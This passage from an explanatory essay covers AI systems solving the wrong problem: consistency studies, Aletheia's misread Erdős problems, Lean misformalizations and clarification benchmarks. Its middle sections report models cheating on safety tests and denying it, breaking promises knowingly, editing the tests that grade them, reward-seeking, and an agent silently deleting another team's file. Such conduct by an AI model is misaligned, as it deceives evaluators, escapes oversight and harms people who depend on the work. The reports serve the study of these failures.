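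### Repeat the run

A misreading tends to recur, because the same words prompt it each time, while slips scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated consistent from inconsistent errors in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models, generally using at least 30 answers to each question. They start from the identity

error = bias² + variance.

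Bias is the distance between the system's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of single answers around that average. Suppose the right delivery time is six days. If every run gives three, bias² is 9 and variance is 0. If half the runs give four and half give eight, the average is right, so bias² is 0 and variance is 4. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total *error-incoherence*, which is 0 in the first example and 1 in the second. (For multiple-choice questions they mainly used a version of the identity built on probabilities.)

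The models' errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer and took more actions. This held for science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance but did not change the bias. A tester who takes the majority answer from many runs will therefore remove slips but not misreadings of the task.

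The paper does not show that misreadings are rare. Its main tests had definite targets, such as the correct option or a set of programming checks. Hägele and colleagues believe these tasks had no meaningful gap between the stated and intended objectives. They worry that where such a gap exists, it would come to account for most of the error as models improve. The models they tested are also well behind today's best.

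Consistency doesn't identify the kind of error either. A system that has learned a false fact will repeat the same solution error every time, while a misreading of an ambiguous request may appear in only some runs. If half the runs assume the manager wants the average and answer three, and the other half correctly answer six, the mean is 4.5, and bias² and variance are both 2.25. Half of the error then counts as incoherent, even though every wrong answer came from the same misreading.

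Other findings on consistency are mixed. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), 90.2 per cent of results were correct in conditions where agents reliably chose the same tools in the same order, against 61.2 per cent where their choices varied, so consistent behaviour is often just a sign of competence. But *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that, on medical questions, more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes than others with equal benchmark performance. The sensible use of repeated runs is to find the recurring answer and then check which problem it solves. Repetition also makes U and C more stable. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that ranking four models on a single run per question changed their order 29.3 per cent of the time.

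### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

The largest published count of wrong-problem errors by an AI system comes from mathematics, where experts can usually agree on whether an argument is valid even if they are unsure what its author was asked. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the many unsolved problems left by Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician. In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematical research agent, on the 700 problems the site then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

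| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker passed as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could mark definitely right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Technically correct, but for a problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

Of the 63 correct arguments, 50 (79 per cent) solved the wrong problem. Nine of the remaining 13 problems already had solutions in the literature.

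The 79 per cent figure applies only to answers that passed Aletheia's checker. The checker looked for faulty reasoning, and a sound argument about a misread question has none, so it probably let misreadings through more easily than reasoning errors. Nobody graded answers to the other 488 problems. The 137 flawed answers may also include misreadings, since the graders didn't need to check which problem a flawed argument addressed.

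The 50 answers are wrong-problem errors by the easiest test, because they are right for some other problem. But they don't give C − U either, which is how many more successes a better statement would have produced. The misread versions were often trivial, and Aletheia might have failed on the real ones. Feng and colleagues planned to propose revised statements, and C would come from running the system again on those. Until then, the 50 measure only how often the problem was wrong.

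Most of the misreadings came from conventions about technical terms. Bloom's site explains how it uses certain terms, but Aletheia had not received those explanations and often chose another legitimate meaning. "Convolution", for example, names at least two operations. A reviewer should put much of the blame for these misreadings on the request. Other problems were misstated, either because someone dropped a condition when copying them or because they were already wrong in Erdős's own papers.

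An answer that comes too easily is a useful warning. If a question that Erdős thought worth asking has a two-line solution, the question was probably misstated. Even so, the slowest part of the project was checking whether a solution already existed and whether it addressed the intended problem. These checks substantially reduced the team's count of meaningful solutions.

### Problems 728 and 75

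In Problem 728, a missing condition made the question trivial. The question is how large the gap *a* + *b* − *n* can be when *a*!·*b*! divides *n*!·(*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. As written, it required *a* and *b* to exceed a fixed fraction of *n* and the gap to exceed a chosen multiple of log *n*, but it set no upper limits. If *b* equals *n*, the gap is *a*, and the condition becomes that *a*!·*n*! divides *n*!·*a*!, which is always true. The gap can therefore be made as large as one likes by choosing a large *a*.

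On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto, who also worked on the Aletheia study, announced a computer-checked proof for Erdős Problem #728. GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied an informal argument, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had turned it into the checked version. According to Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, the proof settled one version of a vague question, and members of the site's forum agreed to regard it as a partial result. They also identified the version they took Erdős to have meant. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a checked proof in which the gap lies between two chosen multiples of log *n*.

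Barreto had in effect run the work again with a reference formulation, and the success of the second attempt suggests that the first had lacked the right formulation. The test was not clean, because the second attempt built on the first. Some people also believed for a while that a human had contributed a mathematical observation, which would have meant that the AI systems had not solved the problem alone. Barreto had to explain that no human had contributed one.

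Later accounts differ on what was wrong with the original wording. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) calls it ambiguous, while *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of mathematical statements in computer-checkable form, lists it as a mathematical error in the source. This affects how to judge the first proof, which answered one permissible reading of the problem if the wording was ambiguous, but an unintended question if the wording was an error.

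There was no such warning with Problem 75, which is about colouring the points of an infinite graph (a network of points joined by lines) so that joined points always have different colours. The task is to find a graph that needs ℵ₁ colours (the smallest uncountable infinity) although every large finite piece of it contains many points with no lines between them. Aletheia answered correctly, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson had published in 2020, and the question it answered was not trivial. Bloom's site had copied that question accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. Feng and colleagues learned only after consulting outside experts that Erdős had misstated the question there, although he had stated it correctly in a 1982 paper and in another from 1995. In a stronger version of the question from the same paper, the missing condition was that the graph should have only ℵ₁ points.

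Reading Aletheia's record would not have revealed a wrong step, because the mistake predated the record by thirty years. Repeating the run might have produced the same sound answer every time. To find the mistake, the tester needed someone who knew the earlier papers.

### What a machine-checked proof certifies

Barreto's first proof had passed a strict check in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Someone writes the claim as a formal statement, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step of the proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The kernel checks the proof against the formal statement alone, without reference to Erdős's papers or how people usually read them. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats comparing the formal statement with the intended mathematics as a separate review.

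Mathematicians call a formal statement that fails this comparison a *misformalization*. One statement in the Formal Conjectures collection defined a polynomial with odd coefficients as one whose every coefficient is odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of the variable, and those above its highest power are all zero. Because zero is even, no polynomial met the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials was automatically true. *h1* (2026) warns that when a question asks for a number, a system allowed to edit the answer can make the statement trivial. For example, it can enter "the largest such number" as the answer and then prove that this number equals itself. *h1* does not count such outputs as solutions.

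*Formal Conjectures* reports 291 misformalizations that contributors have fixed, sorted by where the error entered.

| Where the error entered | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Someone mistranslated a clear and accurate statement | 252 | 87% |
| The source left out something that experts take for granted | 23 | 8% |
| The source was wrong | 16 | 5% |

Translation errors are the most common kind here because writing a statement in Lean adds a step that Aletheia, which worked in ordinary mathematical prose, did not need. Problem 728 is the only one of the 291 that the paper attributes to a mathematical error in the source.

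The number of fixes depends on how hard people have looked, so it is not an error rate. An audit of 100 statements from an early release gives a better idea, finding 14 that were unfaithful to their sources. Seven of these were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. A system could get undeserved credit only on the three weaker statements, and it would fail the four impossible ones however well it worked.

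Formal statements can still contain errors after careful human review. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians formalised and reviewed 50 statements from a leading journal, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra search them for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the formal statements. In seven other cases, the published paper itself had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, that the theorem needed to be true.

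Misformalization is less likely in simpler subject matter, such as conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, which need few elaborate definitions. AlphaProof Nexus, a system that searches for Lean proofs, resolved 44 such conjectures, and *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports that a human reviewed all 44 and found no misformalizations. Finding none in only 44 cases is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent. Adamczewski also points out that misformalized statements are likely to be easier to resolve, so errors will tend to be concentrated among a system's successes, as they were among Aletheia's.

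The same system did less well on Erdős's questions. It resolved nine formal statements from seven problems, but *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) counts only four of those problems as unambiguously settled. One of the others, problem 741, uses the word "density", which has several exact meanings. The system disproved the claim for one meaning and proved it for another, and the claim remains open for a third.

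AI mathematics has advanced far beyond Aletheia's results. Adamczewski and Bloom gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra 68 conjectures that Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty. It resolved two under the standard budget and five over repeated attempts, including a disproof of problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931. OpenAI has proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, which establishes two of the four alternatives in the official statement of a Millennium Prize problem.

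As AI systems get better at solving problems, a growing share of their remaining failures will come from how the problem was formulated, because better solving does not by itself reduce misreading. One protection is to settle the problem statement before anyone has a solution to defend. OpenAI's formal proof about fluid flow used a statement already in the Formal Conjectures collection, with only technical changes. Adamczewski and Bloom chose or reviewed every statement in advance, and where Erdős's wording could be read as several different questions, Bloom picked the one he thought best captured its spirit. Their checker then rejected any proof whose statement did not exactly match theirs.

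## Telling a misread goal from a substituted one

Settling the problem statement in advance protects against a system misreading it, but not against a system that reads it correctly and works towards something else. If the factory's agent schedules 1,000 units when the request was for 1,200, it may have taken 1,200 as an upper limit, a *misreading* that a clearer request will fix. Or its training may have rewarded a low cost per unit, and the agent is pursuing that target instead of the one the factory set. A clearer request may not help with this kind of *substitution*.

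Rerunning the work with the reference formulation can make a substituted goal look like faulty solving. If the agent has the full formulation and still schedules 1,000 units, the result counts as a solving failure, even though the agent planned those units perfectly and more skill would not add the missing 200. If the agent does sound work on the wrong target even after the tester has spelled out the right one, the tester should suspect a substitution and test for it.

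### Ask for the goal, then compare it with the conduct

Before a run, the tester asks the system what it should achieve and what it must not do. Afterwards, someone compares the answer with the record of the system's steps. If the request is to make 1,200 units, a system that writes "make no more than 1,200 units" has misread it. A system that writes "make 1,200 units" but schedules 1,000 has understood the request, and has either made a mistake or pursued another goal. Repeating the run a few times will usually show which, because mistakes vary from run to run.

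In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from testing five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Rules limited what the models could do, and AISI counted going outside those limits as cheating. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five did, and that most would not admit it when the testers asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, which misreading cannot explain. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions that it treated as acceptable. This case is harder to classify, because a system that sincerely thinks a rule allows an exception has misread the rule.

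The denials show the main weakness of this test, which is that training can shape a system's account of its goal, like any other output, to please whoever asks. Asking before the run is safer than asking afterwards, when the system may have something to conceal. But asking early also reminds the system of the goal and may suppress the substitution the tester is looking for, so half of the runs should omit the question. The answer also has to be specific enough for the system's conduct to contradict it, since almost any schedule is compatible with a goal like "produce a good plan."

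### State the goal outright and see whether conduct changes

If a system cheats because it doesn't realise that a shortcut is off limits, telling it so should stop the cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tried this with 22 models on 23 hacking puzzles, where an agent must find a hidden string of text. Each model attempted each puzzle under three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. The first prompt did not mention cheating. The second told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to look up the answer. The third listed forbidden acts and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure.

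Under the first prompt, models passed 41.5 per cent of the puzzles on average but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. The strictest prompt cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed puzzles by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning than without one. Some of the remaining cheating moved from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure.

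The strictest prompt stated the goal more clearly, but it also removed the incentive to cheat, so a system aiming only to pass would have improved too. The drop therefore doesn't show that about three quarters of the cheating was misunderstanding. A cleaner test would state the goal in full and leave out the threat. The 8.5 per cent that remained is better evidence of substitution, although the long list of forbidden acts could also have suggested ways to cheat to some models.

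### Keep the goal fixed and vary what earns a good mark

The online shop's manager wanted a delivery time that 95% of parcels would meet, and the right answer was six days. Suppose a tester gives a system this goal twice, changing only what the system believes about how its answer will be graded.

| System | Marker checks whether 95 in 100 parcels arrive on time | Marker prefers the shortest promise |
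|---|---|---|
| Pursues the manager's goal | Six days | Six days |
| Misreads the goal as the average | Three days | Three days |
| Pursues the mark | Six days | One day |

Only the system that pursues the mark changes its answer. But the test can't detect every substituted goal. If training has given the factory agent a fixed preference for low unit costs, it will schedule 1,000 units whatever the marker checks, just as a system that misread the goal would.

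The change in marking can also be evidence about what people want. A system might reasonably infer that a manager who rewards short promises wants them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a model the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. When the model learned that EU law favoured a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. They solved this by specifying both parties' preferences and making them conflict.

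Capable models may also recognise that they are being tested. In examples that Højmark and colleagues selected, one model chose what users wanted because it expected graders to reward that choice, and another treated the grader's stated preference as a trap. If a tester simply writes the marking scheme into the request, the model may therefore behave differently from how it would outside a test.

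### Substitution by the designers

The best-known case of substitution involves a much simpler program than today's agents. US health systems buy software that picks out patients with complex needs to receive extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used program of this type. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and health systems used this risk score as a measure of how ill the patient was. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Removing the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

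Cost was a proxy target, and forecasting it better would not have helped. In an invented example, two patients are equally ill, but one sees doctors often and will cost 12,000 dollars next year, while the other lives far from a clinic and will cost 7,000. A program that forecasts both figures perfectly still puts the first patient ahead. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the model would have passed conventional validity checks because cost is a reliable, well-measured quantity.

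A program like this has no goal to state, so the tester has to ask its designers what it is meant to do and compare their answer with the column of data it predicts. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that the data scientists may themselves have misunderstood, not realising how far unequal access would distort a prediction based on cost. Whether or not they had, the remedy was to change the target, and Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was much fairer and more accurate. They cautioned that they had studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre.

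Their finding has since become a standard warning. A 2022 checklist for hospital prediction models, *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, calls the fault "label bias" and has reviewers ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Reviewers still have to use their judgement to answer. In 2024, *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* noted that there was no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether models in use would produce biased results.

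### Substitution that a system learns in training

A system can end up pursuing a proxy even if nobody chose one. In *reinforcement learning*, a system makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This can go wrong in two well-known ways.

*Specification gaming* occurs when a system satisfies the objective as its designers wrote it without achieving what they wanted. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. On average, it scored about 20 per cent higher than human players without finishing the race.

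*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when the objective is right but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn the same rewards in training. Højmark and colleagues recall a 2022 example in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so the agent learned to run to the right. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it. A tester can distinguish this failure from the boat's by the score, which was excellent for the boat but collapsed for the coin agent once the coin was moved.

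A language model can learn the more general substitute goal of working out what the grader rewards and supplying it. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research (which tests AI systems for safety) and OpenAI call this *reward-seeking*, and define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeker and a model honestly trying to do the task behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing, so to tell them apart, the experimenters had to change the models' beliefs about the grader.

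They began with pairs of fictional worlds. In one, the grader rewards double quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, and in the other the preferences are reversed. For each party's preference, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as memos and news articles. The documents described what the party preferred and never how an AI system behaved, so that a model could not simply copy the behaviour. The experimenters then trained one copy of the model on each world and gave both copies the same coding tasks. If R is the rate at which a copy uses double quotation marks, the measure is

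gap = R(grader prefers double) − R(grader prefers single).

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. Most comparisons use log-odds instead of raw rates, because a rate close to 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move. Quotation marks, like the two other style features tested, have no correct answer, so following either party's preference doesn't make the model's answer less correct. Teaching the beliefs through training also keeps the request from revealing the test.

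To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exceptions came from the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. They attribute this to how that version was trained, partly because the original model already favoured the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the result.

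They then measured OpenAI's o3 at four stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late stages, while comparisons between other parties changed little. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations and uncertain on the other two.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but then could not complete its coding task without that tool.

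| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both columns the leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late model's 87 per cent was close to its rate before it had seen any documents, so it had already been acting roughly as if the goal were to complete the task. In one run, the model recalled that the leadership treated lying as a failure, wrote "This is explicit deception", and went ahead. A model that writes this has not misunderstood what the leadership wanted, but Højmark and colleagues say they cherry-picked the example, so it does not show how common such reasoning is.

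They also tested two open models that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained on coding tasks until the models learned to edit the tests that scored them. On one measure of coding style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the trained version, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

The o3 results come mostly from short tasks and from one run of a model that newer ones have overtaken. In December 2026, vigji tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Olmo's training may not produce reward-seeking, or the beliefs may not have taken hold. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked, and they warn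 that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret. The evidence so far shows that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but not how often it does.

### Why training favours a substitute

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology to describe how a habit that nobody rewards can spread. In its simplest form, the equation is

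change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*,

where *z* is 1 for an attempt that shows the trait and 0 otherwise, *w* is the factor by which training multiplies that attempt's frequency, and Cov, the covariance, measures how far the two go together. Suppose a tenth of a model's attempts begin by guessing what the grader checks, and training gives these a weight of 1.5 and all others a weight of 1. The average weight is 1.05 and the covariance is 0.045, so the trait's share rises by 0.043, from 10 to 14.3 per cent, in one round. In the paper's toy experiment, reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. A trait that tended to accompany quality still became more common, and one that tended to accompany its absence became rarer.

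Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a formal framework for measuring such pressures. It aims to identify those that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to support the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, with enough diversity, reward-seeking reasoning becomes dominant by the end of training even if it starts out rare. A trick that exploits one game earns no reward in the next, whereas guessing what the grader will reward can earn reward in every game. If the hypothesis holds, the usual remedy for goal misgeneralization, which is to add variety by, for example, moving the coin around, might replace a narrow substitute goal with a general one.

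### What cheating rates measure

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes current figures for how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios. The rates here are for eight of the 20 models tested.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
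| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The spread suggests that capable agents need not cheat often. But the benchmark measures only what agents do, and a misread goal can lead to the same behaviour as cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent may have known that the team needed the file and sacrificed part of the goal to complete the rest, or it may never have checked and so missed a hidden constraint, a requirement that nobody states but that the goal implies. A low cheating rate is also ambiguous, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in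 real use.

### Whether substitution belongs under "wrong problem"

An accountant who falsifies the books understands the question, so it seems odd to say that he solved the wrong problem. In *Dirty Rotten Strategies*, Mitroff and Silvers distinguish solving the wrong problem unintentionally, a Type III error, from doing so on purpose, which they call "Type IV". Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* likewise attributes many unintended shortcuts to "a family of misaligned motivations centered on performing well in training and evaluations".

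The difference in remedies supports this view. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that target beneficial traits improved behaviour across dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training did not cover. An ambiguous sentence in a request would not call for such training. The training may also fail to change a reward-seeker, because, as Højmark and colleagues warn, it might learn only what graders reward in those settings.

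The argument for keeping substitution under "wrong problem" is that a tester can often establish which problem the work solves, but seldom why. The health-risk program had no motive, yet it estimated cost instead of need. With language models, motive and misreading can also blend. A contributor to the forum discussion *RL creates split personas* describes models that talk themselves into believing the developers wanted a plainly bad action. There may be no clear answer to whether such a model has misread its instructions or found an excuse.

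The second argument is better for detection, because a definition that depended on motive would leave many failures unclassified. A substitution also causes the same formulation loss as a misreading with the same result, as in the case of the factory's missing 200 units. The first argument matters when somebody has to repair the system. A tester can account for both by recording every such failure as a wrong-problem error and listing the cause separately as misread, substituted or unknown. The cause for the agent that deleted the other team's file would stay "unknown" until someone had checked what it knew when it went ahead.

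## Testing with requests that leave out or misstate something

After a system fails, as when the agent deleted another team's file, it may be impossible to establish what information it had. A planned test avoids this difficulty. The tester takes a task with a known answer, alters the request in one place, and gives the system both versions. If the system passes the complete version and repeatedly fails the altered one, it can do the work, and the alteration caused the failure. Success on the complete version corresponds to C in the earlier split of failures, and success on the altered version to U.

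### One task, four alterations

In the complete request, the planner at the same invented factory wants the cheapest way to make 1,200 units this month, in addition to the 200 already in stock. As before, each unit costs 10 on regular shifts (up to 1,000 units), 12 on overtime and 20 from the outside firm, so the right plan still costs 12,400.

| Alteration | What the planner writes | Result if the system misses the problem | Good response |
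|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a fact | Nothing about overtime | It outsources 200 units, and the plan costs 14,000 | Ask whether the factory can make more itself |
| Make a fact ambiguous | "We need 1,200 units and have 200 in stock" | It may make only 1,000 and leave the factory 200 short | Ask whether the 1,200 includes the stock |
| Insert a false premise | The outside firm charges 11 (its price list, in the same folder, has 20) | It outsources 200 units at an expected total of 12,200, and the real cost is 14,000 | Point out the conflict between the prices |
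| Request a means that does not serve the end | "Keep costs down by ordering 200 units from the outside firm" | It places the order, and the plan costs 14,000 | Point out that overtime would save 1,600 |

The tester can also control how visible the problem is. If the planner mentions overtime but not its price, the system can't calculate the plan's cost and will probably notice the omission. If the planner never mentions overtime, the request looks complete. Vague wording can be harder to handle than a deletion. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while a deletion may let them see that something is missing.

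The last alteration turns the XY problem into a test. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an online checkout keeps timing out and the user asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the reply got lost, so an agent that adds the module as asked will charge customers twice.

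### Checking that the gap matters

Some alterations make no difference because any competent system can fill the gap. Pu and colleagues therefore ran agents several times on each altered task and sorted the tasks by the results. A gap is *benign* if every run succeeds in the same way, *divergent* if only some succeed or the results vary, and *outcome-critical* if every run fails. When all the runs failed identically, Pu and colleagues used a language model to check whether the runs had correctly completed the altered request. If they had, the altered request was a new task and was discarded. For example, removing the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a complete request for all users.

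This rule makes sense when testing whether a system asks questions, since nobody can blame a system for not asking about an age range it had no reason to suspect. But it would also discard the factory request without overtime if every run returned the 14,000 plan. The filter removes some of the clearest wrong-problem errors, in which a system competently and consistently does something other than what the user needed. It removed 18 of 233 candidates from one of the three sources. A tester who wants to study such errors should keep the removed tasks in a separate group.

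*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses two simpler checks on its tasks. When models can't ask questions, their pass rate on a task must be no higher than 5 per cent, which shows that they can't guess the missing facts. When models are given all the facts, at least one model's pass rate must approach 90 per cent, which shows that the missing facts are the main obstacle.

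### Who can answer

If the system may ask questions, the tester needs a *simulated user*, a program that plays the client and gives out the withheld facts only when asked. In *HiL-Bench*, this program returns a fact if a question targets one of the gaps in the request and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". Many of the gaps become apparent only after the system starts working. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's questions targeted 61 per cent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11 per cent when it had just the task description.

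Liu and colleagues instead simulate a user who doesn't know the missing requirements. The agent has to work them out from the project's code, records and experiments, or deliver something faulty and be told what went wrong. Asking the user helps little in that test, so the tester should decide in advance whether the agent should respond to a gap by asking or by investigating.

### Measures of asking

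Measuring only how often a system asks questions when something is missing is misleading. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave models software problems either in full or as summaries that omitted details, and varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions.

| Model and encouragement | Asked when details were missing | Asked when nothing was missing | Right decisions |
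|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate | 91% | 24% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, moderate | 91% | 95% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 82% | 3% | 89% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, any | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama asked equally often when details were missing, but Llama asked slightly more often when nothing was missing than when something was, so it wasn't responding to the gaps. Qwen never asked, yet it made the right decision about whether to ask half the time, because about half the problems were complete. If nine requests in ten were complete, never asking would be right 90 per cent of the time. The tester should therefore report how often a system asks when details are missing and how often it asks when none are. *CLEAT* (2026) also found that methods with similar asking rates can differ substantially in how well they judge when to ask.

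The value of the questions matters too. Trinh and colleagues combine *precision*, the share of questions that target a real gap, with *recall*, the share of gaps that the questions resolve:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which are relevant and resolve one gap each, its recall is 80 per cent, its precision is 8 per cent and its Ask-F1 is 14.5 per cent.

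Pu and colleagues measure how much success improves per question. On one set of tasks, being able to ask questions raised the success rates of both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions. Requiring more questions has diminishing returns. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) found that agents writing database queries often stopped asking too early, and that making them continue could recover substantial performance. But as the required number grew, more of the extra questions were about unimportant details or things the user could not answer.

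*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the damage a wrong guess can do, which the measures above do not capture. It uses 69 routine maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch of a software project, each worded in 32 ways. The wordings vary in how clearly they identify the action and its target, and in how far a mistake would spread. A program compares the environment before and after each run. In runs where agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the time, depending on the agent. Signs that a mistake would do serious damage barely made them less willing to act. Only one wording in 32 was fully explicit, and agents did not need approval for each action, so these rates apply to vague requests carried out without supervision.

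### Results on software tasks

In another *Ambig-SWE* experiment, the models had to ask questions about the summarised problems. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of its success rate on the complete problems, and Llama 3.1 reached 54 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 also got nearly as much information from four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six, because it read the code first and asked only for what it could not find there.

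In April 2026, Trinh and colleagues reported that the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 39 per cent of *HiL-Bench*'s database tasks when it had to decide for itself what to ask, against 91 per cent when it had all the facts. No model solved more than 10 per cent of the software engineering tasks. Newer models have much higher scores on the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page. Muse Wonder 1.0 has 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 has 77.3 and Grok 4.7 has 76.0, compared with 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6.

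Requirements that the user does not know about seem harder. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the success rates of eight leading models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower when they received the user's partial instruction instead of the full specification. Giving the models four attempts, with a report of what had gone wrong after each failure, did not close the gap. The drop depends partly on how much the tester hides, and in these tests the opening instruction covered at most two of the five requirements. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the smallest drop, scores only 32.3 on the *HiL-Bench* leaderboard, so newer models may do better on Liu and colleagues' tests as well.

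### AM-Bench: missing and ambiguous information

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of gap by adapting 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions and compiling a sales report, and writing seven versions of each. One version is complete. In each of the others, the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or a constraint is ambiguous or missing. For example, one complete request asks for the number of lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal asks for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal identifies the file without asking for anything.

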